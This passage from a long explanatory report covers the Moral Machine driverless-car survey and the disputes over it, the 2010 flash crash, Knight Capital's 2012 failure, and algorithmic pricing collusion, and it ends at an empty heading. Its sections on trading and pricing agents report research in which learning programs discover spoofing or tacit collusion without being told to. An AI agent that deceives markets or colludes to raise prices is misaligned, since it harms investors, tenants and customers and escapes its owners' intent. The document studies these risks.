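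The clusters match what other surveys had shown about cultures. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its Moral Machine preferences tended to differ (a correlation of 0.49). But some countries had barely 100 respondents while the largest group had 448,125, so the positions of countries with few respondents on the map are much less certain.

### Disputes over the method

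The Moral Machine's users were people who had come across the site and wanted to play, not a random sample. The huge number of clicks doesn't fix this. The standard error for age was only 0.0008, but it measures chance variation among the site's users and leaves out any difference between them and everyone else.

Awad and colleagues admitted that their sample might not match the population of any country and told policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. They defended the data by citing its match with known cultural clusters, the link between a country's answers and its economy, and a reanalysis that reweighted users to resemble their country's population. They also argued that their users were probably similar to early buyers of driverless cars. The match with other surveys is decent evidence that the answers weren't random, but it doesn't establish that 74.5% is the right figure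 for people in general.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) criticized the website for forcing users to choose whom to kill. A user who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to kill either the men or the women. Bigman and Gray put simplified versions of the choices to 2,352 people in the US and Britain. About half had two options, as on the website, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. With two options, 87.7% saved women over men, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it.

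Bigman and Gray also asked what would have happened if the website had made users choose between black and white people. The totals might have revealed racial bias, but they would not have shown that anybody wanted racist cars on the road. In another of their studies, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that decided by features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also took account of age, gender and status.

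Awad and colleagues, replying to Bigman and Gray, objected that the first two options mentioned killing one group to save another, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. The same policy would sound much worse if described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a further study in which the third option mentioned killing. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues noted that the new wording cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

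In Awad and colleagues' data, 585,531 users set sliders after their 13 decisions to show how much each attribute should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. For age, most users still leaned towards the young. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards repeating them.

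The two teams largely agree that few people would openly endorse a car that ranked victims by gender or status, and that the clicks alone are a poor guide to people's views on those attributes. They disagree about age. Roughly 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, but the slider users did not. Perhaps, as Awad and colleagues suggest, people have no settled view about age and give different answers to different questions.

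A third criticism is that the Moral Machine treats everybody's identity, and exactly who will die, as certain. Awad and colleagues called this "technologically unrealistic" but said they needed it to keep the project manageable. They also argued, Inside Science reported, that small risks add up. A car that leaves cyclists slightly more room may put its own passengers slightly closer to oncoming traffic, and over millions of journeys either more cyclists or more passengers will die. They call this the statistical trolley problem. This fairly describes a real trade-off, but the website had no questions about small risks, and somebody who would save one child over one pensioner may not want a car to give every pensioner a little less room.

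These experiments record which outcomes people prefer under stated conditions, how the preferences vary between countries, and how much the answers change with the question. Unlike an audit study of a deployed system, they recorded only what members of the public thought an imaginary car should do. They therefore provide no evidence of how often a real car faces such a choice, whether its sensors can tell a boy from a small adult, or whether its software compares potential victims at all. The format was easy to reuse, and researchers later put the same dilemmas to AI language models.

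The website's creators were not entirely consistent about what the results were for. Awad and Dsouza wrote that they had never proposed using the data to train real cars and only wanted to start a conversation. In *Nature*, however, Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences might be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", or at least topics that policymakers had to consider.

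### Obama, Mercedes and the German rules

President Barack Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired* and chose to talk about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, where Rahwan worked. According to MIT News, the interview went online on 12 October and ranged from cybersecurity to diversity in technology. When they discussed how to build society's values into AI, Obama turned to driverless cars. *Machine values with Joi Ito and Barack Obama* reproduces the passage, in which he described a car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its occupant, and asked, "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?"

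Obama said he got the example from Ito over lunch. Two years later, Awad and colleagues cited the interview to support their claim that agreement on these rules would be important. Obama's interest is good evidence of how far the dilemma had spread, but it is not independent evidence that the dilemma mattered, because he got the idea from the director of the researchers' own institution. He also said that AI could increase inequality and hold down wages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence*.

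That same month, Mercedes-Benz manager Christoph von Hugo got into trouble for telling *Car and Driver* at the Paris motor show that the company's future driverless cars would give priority to the people inside them, as WGBH (2016) reported. He argued that a car might sacrifice its occupants to save some pedestrians, but crashes are complicated and nobody knows what will happen to those pedestrians next, so "you save the ones you know you can save". Von Hugo was rejecting the dilemma's essential assumption that outcomes are certain.

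The headlines left out the uncertainty. Brown's article for Inverse was titled *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*, and several other outlets ran similar headlines. Fortune (2016) linked the remark to the *Science* survey and expected the policy to appeal to buyers. Within days Mercedes insisted that von Hugo had been misquoted. In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) cites an 18 October statement from Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, whose title denies that programmers or automated systems are allowed to weigh the value of human lives. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* adds that the company now called such a preference illegal.

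The episode shows that a carmaker could suffer for answering the question in public. It is not evidence that any Mercedes car contained a rule for choosing victims, or that engineers changed any code afterwards. Casey thought companies would program their cars to minimise legal liability, whatever moral philosophers advised.

In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving published a report that Awad and colleagues describe as the first official attempt to guide such choices. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animal life when a car cannot avoid harm. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more.

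The commission reported more than a year before the Moral Machine results appeared in *Nature*, so it cannot have drawn on them. Rule 7 agrees with what most users of the website wanted, but the ban on considering age conflicts with one of their three strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues warned that a government with such a ban would have to explain it, and would face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed children, but they did not conclude that the commission was wrong. Bigman and Gray cite the ban on considering age as an example of the equal treatment that most people want, according to their evidence.

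## What trading software did, and who examined it

When Gary Marcus published his essay about the school bus in November 2012, trading agents had already played a part in two large failures on American markets and were doing much of the everyday trading. High-frequency trading firms use very fast programs to buy and sell for their own profit many times a day, and they usually end the day holding almost nothing. In January 2010, the SEC's *Concept release on equity market structure* (2010) reported that these firms were typically estimated to account for 50% or more of US share trading.

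This figure is fairly rough. The SEC cited press reports for it, with Reuters giving 60% and the *Wall Street Journal* more than half, and admitted that nobody had clearly defined high-frequency trading. The figure also leaves out the programs that brokers use to carry out customers' orders, so the share for all trading agents was probably higher.

*The Flash Crash*, by the economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives a better measurement for one market, using records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini between 3 and 6 May 2010. On the first three of those days, about 15 high-frequency accounts made up 34% of the volume.

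### The crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the flash crash together. Their staff published preliminary findings on 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The trade publication FOW summarized the full report in detail in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

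By 2.30 that afternoon in New York, worries about European government debt had pushed US shares down about 2.5%. Many buyers were holding back, and standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. At 2.32 a fund manager, which the press widely identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion, apparently to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It had made a sale at least that large within the previous year, but had taken five hours over it and done part of the work by hand. This time it gave the whole order to a program with a simple rule:

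contracts to sell = 0.09 × contracts traded by everyone in the previous minute

The rule took no account of price or time. The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler (2010), said in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* that once the order was in the program, it was as if the order was "on auto-pilot in an otherwise fragile market".

Under the rule, the program sold faster when trading volume was high, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. Suppose, with invented figures, that traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the firms that bought those contracts quickly resell them to one another, volume might double to 40,000, and the program would then sell 3,600, even though nobody new has agreed to hold a contract.

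This is roughly what happened. High-frequency firms were among the first to buy from the fund, and built up about 3,300 contracts. They seldom hold many more than that, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. Meanwhile the fund's program sold faster because trading volume was rising, and the price fell about 3%. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing orders to buy fell to $58 million.

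At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers began to return and the price started to recover. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51.

By then, shares in individual companies were in trouble too. Some firms had programmed their trading agents to shut down after extreme price moves, and their staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew, leaving few serious offers, and some orders were matched with "stub quotes", absurd prices such as a penny or $100,000 that dealers had posted only because a rule required them to always quote a price. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. Many of these trades began as orders from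 ordinary investors, including stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level.

The exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from earlier ones, so someone whose shares sold at 55% below their earlier price got nothing back. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes were sold within 10% of their price at 2:40 p.m.

Most of the programs followed rules that their owners could have defended, such as limiting a firm's holdings or stopping trading when prices looked wrong. Wallach and Allen's imaginary bank committed fraud through a combination of its own sound rules, but in May 2010 the rules belonged to different firms, and no firm could have found the problem by checking only its own software. The fund's program was harder to defend, because a price limit would have obviously improved it. In October, Gensler asked questions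 that a machine ethicist could have asked: whether brokers should have to use such limits and monitor large automated orders, and whether their customers might also be obliged to trade in an orderly way.

### Disputes over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency firms had behaved differently during the crash. They picked out accounts that traded heavily but held little, and labelled the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They measured, second by second, how these accounts' holdings moved with prices on the three previous days, and found that the relationship did not change when prices collapsed. It did change for slower traders who also bought and sold all day. The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

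This doesn't clear the fast traders, who sold about 2,000 contracts at a bad moment. It suggests that a program can behave exactly as it does on an ordinary day and still make a crash worse. An engineer who tested one of these programs by watching it from 3 to 5 May might have seen nothing wrong.

However, the finding does not independently support the official account, because the regulators had partly relied on an early version of the same research and all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund had never sent orders designed to trade immediately, which would make it a less likely culprit, but the finance scholars Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were. Another team found signs of trouble in the flow of orders hours before the crash.

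In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders. The authorities alleged that he had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea is good evidence that he spoofed, but it does not show how much of the fall he caused. Kirilenko and colleagues' data cannot show this either, because they cover only completed trades, and spoofers intend to cancel their orders before they trade.

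### Knight Capital's missing counter

The cause of the Knight Capital failure is much clearer. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it began with code called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Knight's order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the completed child orders and stopped the program once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

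In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg.

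From about 8.01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. After the market opened at 9.30, the eighth server, which had no working counter, kept sending child orders for 212 parent orders that were already filled. This led to 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each parent order.

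After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop the orders. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million, while other sources put it at about $440 million. Knight's trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

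A machine ethicist would have had little to add here, because Power Peg's failure involved no hard choice. A program with excellent moral principles would have done the same damage if it had also registered the orders as unfilled. The SEC identified a much more ordinary remedy, a control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. This would have made the router what James Moor called an implicit ethical agent, one with built-in safeguards. Moor thought the field should not settle for agents of this kind.

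### Regulators, economists and ethicists

Four months before the flash crash, the SEC was already examining trading software. It asked whether fast traders' orders were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed", and whether those traders should have to leave an order open for at least a second. It also asked whether it was unfair for a broker to have better trading tools than its customers. This suggests that the regulator had noticed the problem before the crash but had not yet acted on it.

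Regulators moved quickly after the crash. From 10 June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 company stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, and the exchanges later extended the rule to other shares. The SEC also banned stub quotes (InvestmentNews, *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*). In November 2010 it adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders. Regulators had therefore foreseen this type of failure by August 2012, but Knight, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, had not followed the rule properly and paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under it. More research on how programs should reason would probably not have helped with this failure to comply.

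Ethicists wrote about automated trading too, though less than economists did. By 2013, some had pointed out that traders, programmers and financial analysts worked under separate professional codes, none of which covered automation well enough. Even if a programmer meets the standards of software engineering and a trader meets those of finance, the investors who rely on their joint product may have no protection. These ethicists suggested building a shared standard from quality management, the methods manufacturers use to keep defects out of their products.

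Quebec's Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, a public advisory body, also examined the subject in *Ethical issues of high-frequency trading* (2017). It adopted its position in April 2016. The commission described values that can conflict in these markets, including freedom, equality, honest signals about what a trader intends to do, and avoiding harm. For example, a firm that pays to put its computers next to the exchange's receives prices sooner than its rivals. Anyone may buy this advantage, so everyone is equal in principle, but the commission asked whether the price keeps most people out.

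The commission wanted regulators to keep an archive of trading algorithms, make software developers more liable for failures, and consider slowing the market slightly. Its evidence that fast trading can destabilise markets included a 2012 report by the UK Government Office for Science, whose Foresight programme had run a large project on computer trading. But the commission complained that there was too little research on the effects of fast trading, that the research came from too few disciplines, and that the financial industry had paid for some of it.

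These efforts weaken the case that trading software was neglected overall, but they do less to fill the gap in machine ethics. The Quebec commission and the regulators mostly asked what firms, exchanges and governments should do, which is computer ethics as Allen and colleagues defined it. They seldom asked which principles a trading agent should use to decide whether to send an order. Their focus may have been right, since the known failures called for price limits, counters and pauses.

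### Harm that leaves no incident

Events usually get into incident records because they are sudden and large. Knight's failure had a starting time, a known loss and a firm to blame. Small losses spread over millions of people have none of these. Suppose, with invented figures, that fast traders cost other investors a tenth of a cent per share on 6 billion shares a day. No investor would notice a single instance, but the total would be $6 million a day, or $1.5 billion over 250 trading days, more than three times Knight's loss.

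Some evidence suggests this kind of harm is real. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in seconds when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold, the price rose in the following second and stayed higher for the next 20. This fits a theory that fast traders accept offers that slower traders have not had time to update. In a footnote, the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie quotes an estimate that fast trading cost other Australian investors $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion a year. The estimate came from a group representing pension funds, which had an interest in a high figure.

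Automated trading also had benefits, and incident records miss those too. The SEC cited research on shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange which found that the average effective spread on small trades, roughly the cost of buying a share and selling it again, fell from 10.2 cents in 1993–2000 to 2.2 cents in 2001–2008. Automation doesn't explain the whole fall, because US exchanges also switched from pricing shares in fractions of a dollar to pricing them in cents at about the start of the second period. Over the same years, the number of shares on offer at the best prices dropped by about three-quarters. It is therefore harder to determine whether ordinary investors gained or lost overall than to determine what went wrong at Knight.

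Many events are also too brief for anyone to report. The computer scientist Michael Wellman, in his 2016 talk *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, cited a count of 18,520 extreme price jumps over five years, or about 15 every trading day, all too fast for people to react to. The researchers who counted them thought that interacting programs must be responsible, though Wellman mentioned another explanation, a special type of order that can bypass the best available price.

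### Agents that could learn to manipulate

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, funded Michael Wellman's work on trading agents, so at least one funder of AI safety research considered trading software worth studying. Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (2016) gives the recommended grant as $200,000 and lists a paper on the ethics of these agents that Wellman and the finance professor Uday Rajan wrote for a 2016 workshop. Wellman hoped that experience with present-day agents would help people deal with far more capable ones. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Episode #22* (2017), a podcast interview with Wellman and Rajan, ends with lessons for the problem of controlling AI.

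Their main worry was that a trading agent might learn on its own how to manipulate a market. Wellman described four levels of behaviour for an agent that profits from arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. At the first level, the agent only looks for price differences. At the second, it tries to widen them by moving the market, for instance by spoofing. At the third, it creates new differences, perhaps by inventing a financial product. At the fourth, it subverts the market maliciously. The programmer may have given the agent the same goal of making money at every level.

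Wellman illustrated the second level with a case from the UK's financial regulator about the trader Michael Coscia. Coscia's program offered to buy 17 lots at 115.86. Over the next quarter of a second, it placed orders to sell 261 lots at slightly higher prices. Other traders could take this as a sign that the price was about to fall, and somebody sold Coscia the 17 lots. The program cancelled its sell orders at once, then did the same in reverse and sold the 17 lots at 115.88. The whole sequence took 0.609 seconds.

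Under US law, whether an order counts as spoofing depends on the trader's intent to cancel it. Coscia's program followed a person's plan, but a learning agent might try millions of patterns of orders and find that placing large orders and cancelling them tends to be profitable. Nobody would have told it to deceive anyone, and it is unclear whose intent a prosecutor would have to prove. This is a problem for machine ethics in the narrow sense, because somebody has to decide what the agent may learn to do and how to build that limit into it.

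In 2016 the danger was mostly hypothetical. Wellman's team had reproduced spoofing in a simulated market and found that it could fool agents that learn from other traders' orders, but Wellman still listed as an open question whether an agent could discover manipulation by itself. He told Kumar that researchers could not tell how much market manipulation firms had already automated. Such secrecy makes trading software harder for outsiders to study than self-driving dilemmas, which anyone with a website can survey people about.

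In *Driverless Finance*, the law professor Hilary Allen (2020) wrote that safety was at the forefront of debate about driverless cars but figured "much less prominently" in discussions of financial algorithms. One of her examples was a 2018 US Treasury report on financial technology, which hardly mentioned how machine learning might affect the stability of the financial system. She feared that many firms would come to rely on a few similar algorithms, which would all make the same mistake at once. She wanted regulators involved while firms were still designing their algorithms.

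Hilary Allen's comparison is only partial evidence of unequal allocation. She was writing about public policy, and the safety work she meant was testing cars before sale, not trolley cases. She also said she was not trying to be even-handed. An international group of financial regulators had concluded in 2017 that new financial technology posed no compelling risk to stability at that point. She replied, correctly, that these businesses had not yet been through a crisis, but this leaves the size of the risk unknown.

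Wellman's open question now has an answer, at least in simulation. In a paper for the European Central Bank, the economist Itay Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), describes experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which the traders are programs that learn by trial and error. Each program uses Q-learning, which means that it keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every situation. After each trade, it updates one entry:

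new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

α is the weight given to new experience, and the latest result includes the profit just made and the payoff expected afterwards. If α is 0.1, the old estimate is 50 and the latest result is 80, the new estimate is 53. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, and it tries others less often as it learns.

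In the first set of experiments, several such programs received information about what an asset was worth. If each traded heavily on it, their orders would move the price and reduce one another's profits. A cartel would trade less and earn more. The programs could not communicate, yet in many conditions they ended up trading less and earning more than competitors would.

The programs learned to avoid heavy trading in two ways. When there was little random trading in the market, they learned that heavy trading would push the price past a threshold, after which the others would trade aggressively and everyone's profits would fall. When there was a lot of random trading, each program got poor results from heavy trading a few times and gave it up too soon, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In both cases, other people faced less informative prices and found it harder to trade.

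The second set of experiments used programs that could also plan ahead. When good news raised the value of an asset, the programs pushed its price up further than the news justified, then sold to traders who buy whatever is rising. Again they coordinated without communicating. Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, and Goldstein argues that this approach may have to change. Regulators face the same difficulty when pricing agents keep shop prices high.

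Goldstein is rather too confident that these results will carry over to real markets. He argues that programs, unlike human volunteers, do not know whether they are in an experiment. But a program can still behave differently in a real market because the market differs from the simulation. In Goldstein's own experiments, the collusion disappeared when there was a moderate amount of random trading. Real markets also contain human traders, and engineers who rewrite programs that lose money. Researchers cannot yet check the result against market records because, as Goldstein says, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

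## What pricing and advertising software did, and who examined it

In the spring of 2011, two sellers on Amazon were asking more than a million dollars each for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book that other sellers offered second-hand from $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes reloading the page until the pattern became clear. Both sellers were using pricing agents. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

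0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of almost 27% a day.

When Eisen's lab found the book, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, or 10.78 times as much. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio by the logarithm of the multiplier gives the number of rounds:

ln 10.78 ÷ ln 1.2684 ≈ 2.378 ÷ 0.2378 ≈ 10

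The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. The price would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to climb from $134.97 to the peak, so the programs may have run unwatched for some time before Eisen saw the prices.

Each rule was reasonable by itself. Profnath apparently wanted to have the lowest price by a small amount. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if anybody placed an order, so it needed a markup. Prices climbed because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If both sellers had undercut each other, the product would have been below 1 and prices would have fallen until one program reached its minimum. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb.

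The $23 million price for a book about flies was apparently harmless, since hardly anybody would pay it. Pricing software can do more damage by keeping prices a few per cent too high, because customers keep buying and have no competitive price for comparison.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that start without a rule and learn one through Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Goldstein's simulated traders also used.

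In their main experiment, two programs sell competing products in a simulated market. In each period, both simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. The lowest is slightly below the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, and the highest is slightly above the price a monopolist would charge. The only past prices available to each program are the two from the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs, the program estimates the value of charging each of the 15 prices next, so it keeps a table of 3,375 estimates. It experiments less as it learns. The economists let the programs play until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, and ran 1,000 such sessions for each experiment.

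They measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

For example, if competition would give each seller a profit of $100 and a perfect cartel would give it $150, a seller earning $140 has a Δ of 0.8. In the experiments, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every tested combination of learning speed and experimentation. In the paper's chosen example, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

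High prices could mean that the programs had learned to collude or that they had failed to discover that price cuts were profitable. To distinguish between these explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and observed how the other responded. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically cut its price by 13% in the next period, to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to their original levels after five to seven periods. The forced price cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

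An invented example shows why such a response could keep prices high. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at the high price. One undercuts the other and earns $14 that day, but the resulting price war leaves it with $6, $8 and $9 on the next three days. It earns $37 over the four days, when it would have earned $40 by leaving its price alone.

Two further results fit this explanation. Programs with no memory, which could not respond to a price cut, made only modest extra profits, and so did programs that gave little weight to future profits. When a dollar in the next period counted for only 35 cents, Δ fell to 0.16.

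*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) rebuilt the experiment and reproduced both the high prices and the dip and recovery after a forced cut, but it challenges the explanation for the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off, tested the finished programs, and found that the dip and recovery did not by themselves show that one program was punishing the other. They argue that the programs' responses deter only a price cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose, and that prices stay high because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable.

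*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Once Q-learning sellers stop experimenting, they can get stuck at a high price without ever learning how profitable undercutting would be. Some economists call this "spurious" collusion and reserve "genuine" collusion for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Customers pay the same either way, but the distinction affects how long the high prices are likely to last, because an engineer with better software could make money by undercutting a rival whose high price results only from incomplete learning. Calvano and colleagues themselves argued that firms would quickly drop programs that failed badly at making money.

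These simulations also differ from real retail pricing. At a typical setting, learning took an average of 850,000 periods. That would be about 19 months for a shop that changed its price every minute and more than 2,300 years for one that changed it daily, although the simulated prices started to rise well before learning finished. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of the experiments use Q-learning, which is not known to be widespread in commercial pricing, and that the collusion can disappear with other learning methods or more experimentation.

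### German petrol stations

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. They have to report their prices to a public authority, and pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to stations' margins (the gap between their prices and their costs) after they adopted the software.

The stations did not announce whether they had bought the software, so the economists had to infer it. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov, describe the method in a 2023 article with the same short title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to the local weather. If at least two of these changed abruptly within four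 weeks, they classed the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when software firms were advertising the product.

Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading if, for example, stations that expected higher margins were more likely to buy the software. To avoid this problem, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. When a head office subsidises the software, its stations become more likely to adopt it for reasons that have little to do with local conditions. The economists estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

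The effect varied with local competition. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in places where none had. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Adopters with one or two local competitors also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

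This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, though not that the programs had learned to collude. A program that an engineer had set to match every price cut immediately would have much the same effect, because a rival would gain nothing by cutting. The result also depends on having identified the adopters correctly, and on head offices not having changed anything else that raised margins at the same time. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any of the firms. A 40% higher margin also raises the pump price by much less than 40%. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40 (invented figures), the higher margin adds 3.2 cents, a little over 2% of the price.

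### From posters to rents

The law is easy to apply when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015, US prosecutors charged David Topkins, a former executive of an online poster seller, with fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace between September 2013 and January 2014. Topkins and the other sellers had first agreed on prices, then adopted pricing algorithms and wrote code to carry out the agreement, according to the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. Because the sellers had made the decision to fix prices themselves, a court could treat the code much as it would treat a letter between the conspirators.

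Rent-setting software is a harder case, because the landlords who use it may never speak to each other. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend a rent for each apartment. A government complaint in August 2024 alleged that two of these programs used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. It also alleged that RealPage had designed the software to align rents, with "guardrails" that overrode the normal calculation and tended to push rents up. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes both allegations and the settlement that followed in November 2025.

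Under the settlement, RealPage may generally not use competitors' confidential data to calculate recommendations. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. Landlords must choose any limit on how far a rent can move, and the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. WSOC-TV confirmed that North Carolina's own case was continuing. RealPage has since argued that the federal settlement makes the states' claims pointless, which a group of states disputes, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

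Tenants had separately filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny the allegations. According to Angeion Group's official website for claimants, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court had not decided who was right. Companies may settle to avoid the risk of a trial, so the amount is poor evidence of how much the software raised rents.

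RealPage's software is only sometimes a deployed agent in the strict sense. In some cases, a property manager reviews each recommendation and approves the rent. But the software can also accept its own recommendations automatically, under conditions that the settlement now requires each landlord to set.

State legislatures restricted pricing software without waiting for the courts. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bans the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The term covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The law also forbids coercing somebody into adopting a recommended price, but does not define coercion. New York went further on housing and banned landlords from using algorithmic pricing to set rents, according to Vinson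 & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*. Connecticut also bans algorithmic rent-setting. New York also requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* reports that a federal judge upheld this rule after industry groups challenged it as a breach of free speech. New York's legislators are now considering a broader ban in its place, according to PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes*.

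These laws deal mainly with shared software, shared data and personal data. Two shops that each ran their own learning program and watched only each other's public prices would probably fall outside California's ban, because they would share no algorithm and have no agreement. Similarly, Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, even if prices rise as a result. They suggest that regulators could test programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. But if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, regulators using such a test could conclude that prices are high because programs punish price cuts, when the prices have another cause.

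### How a neutral campaign can reach fewer women

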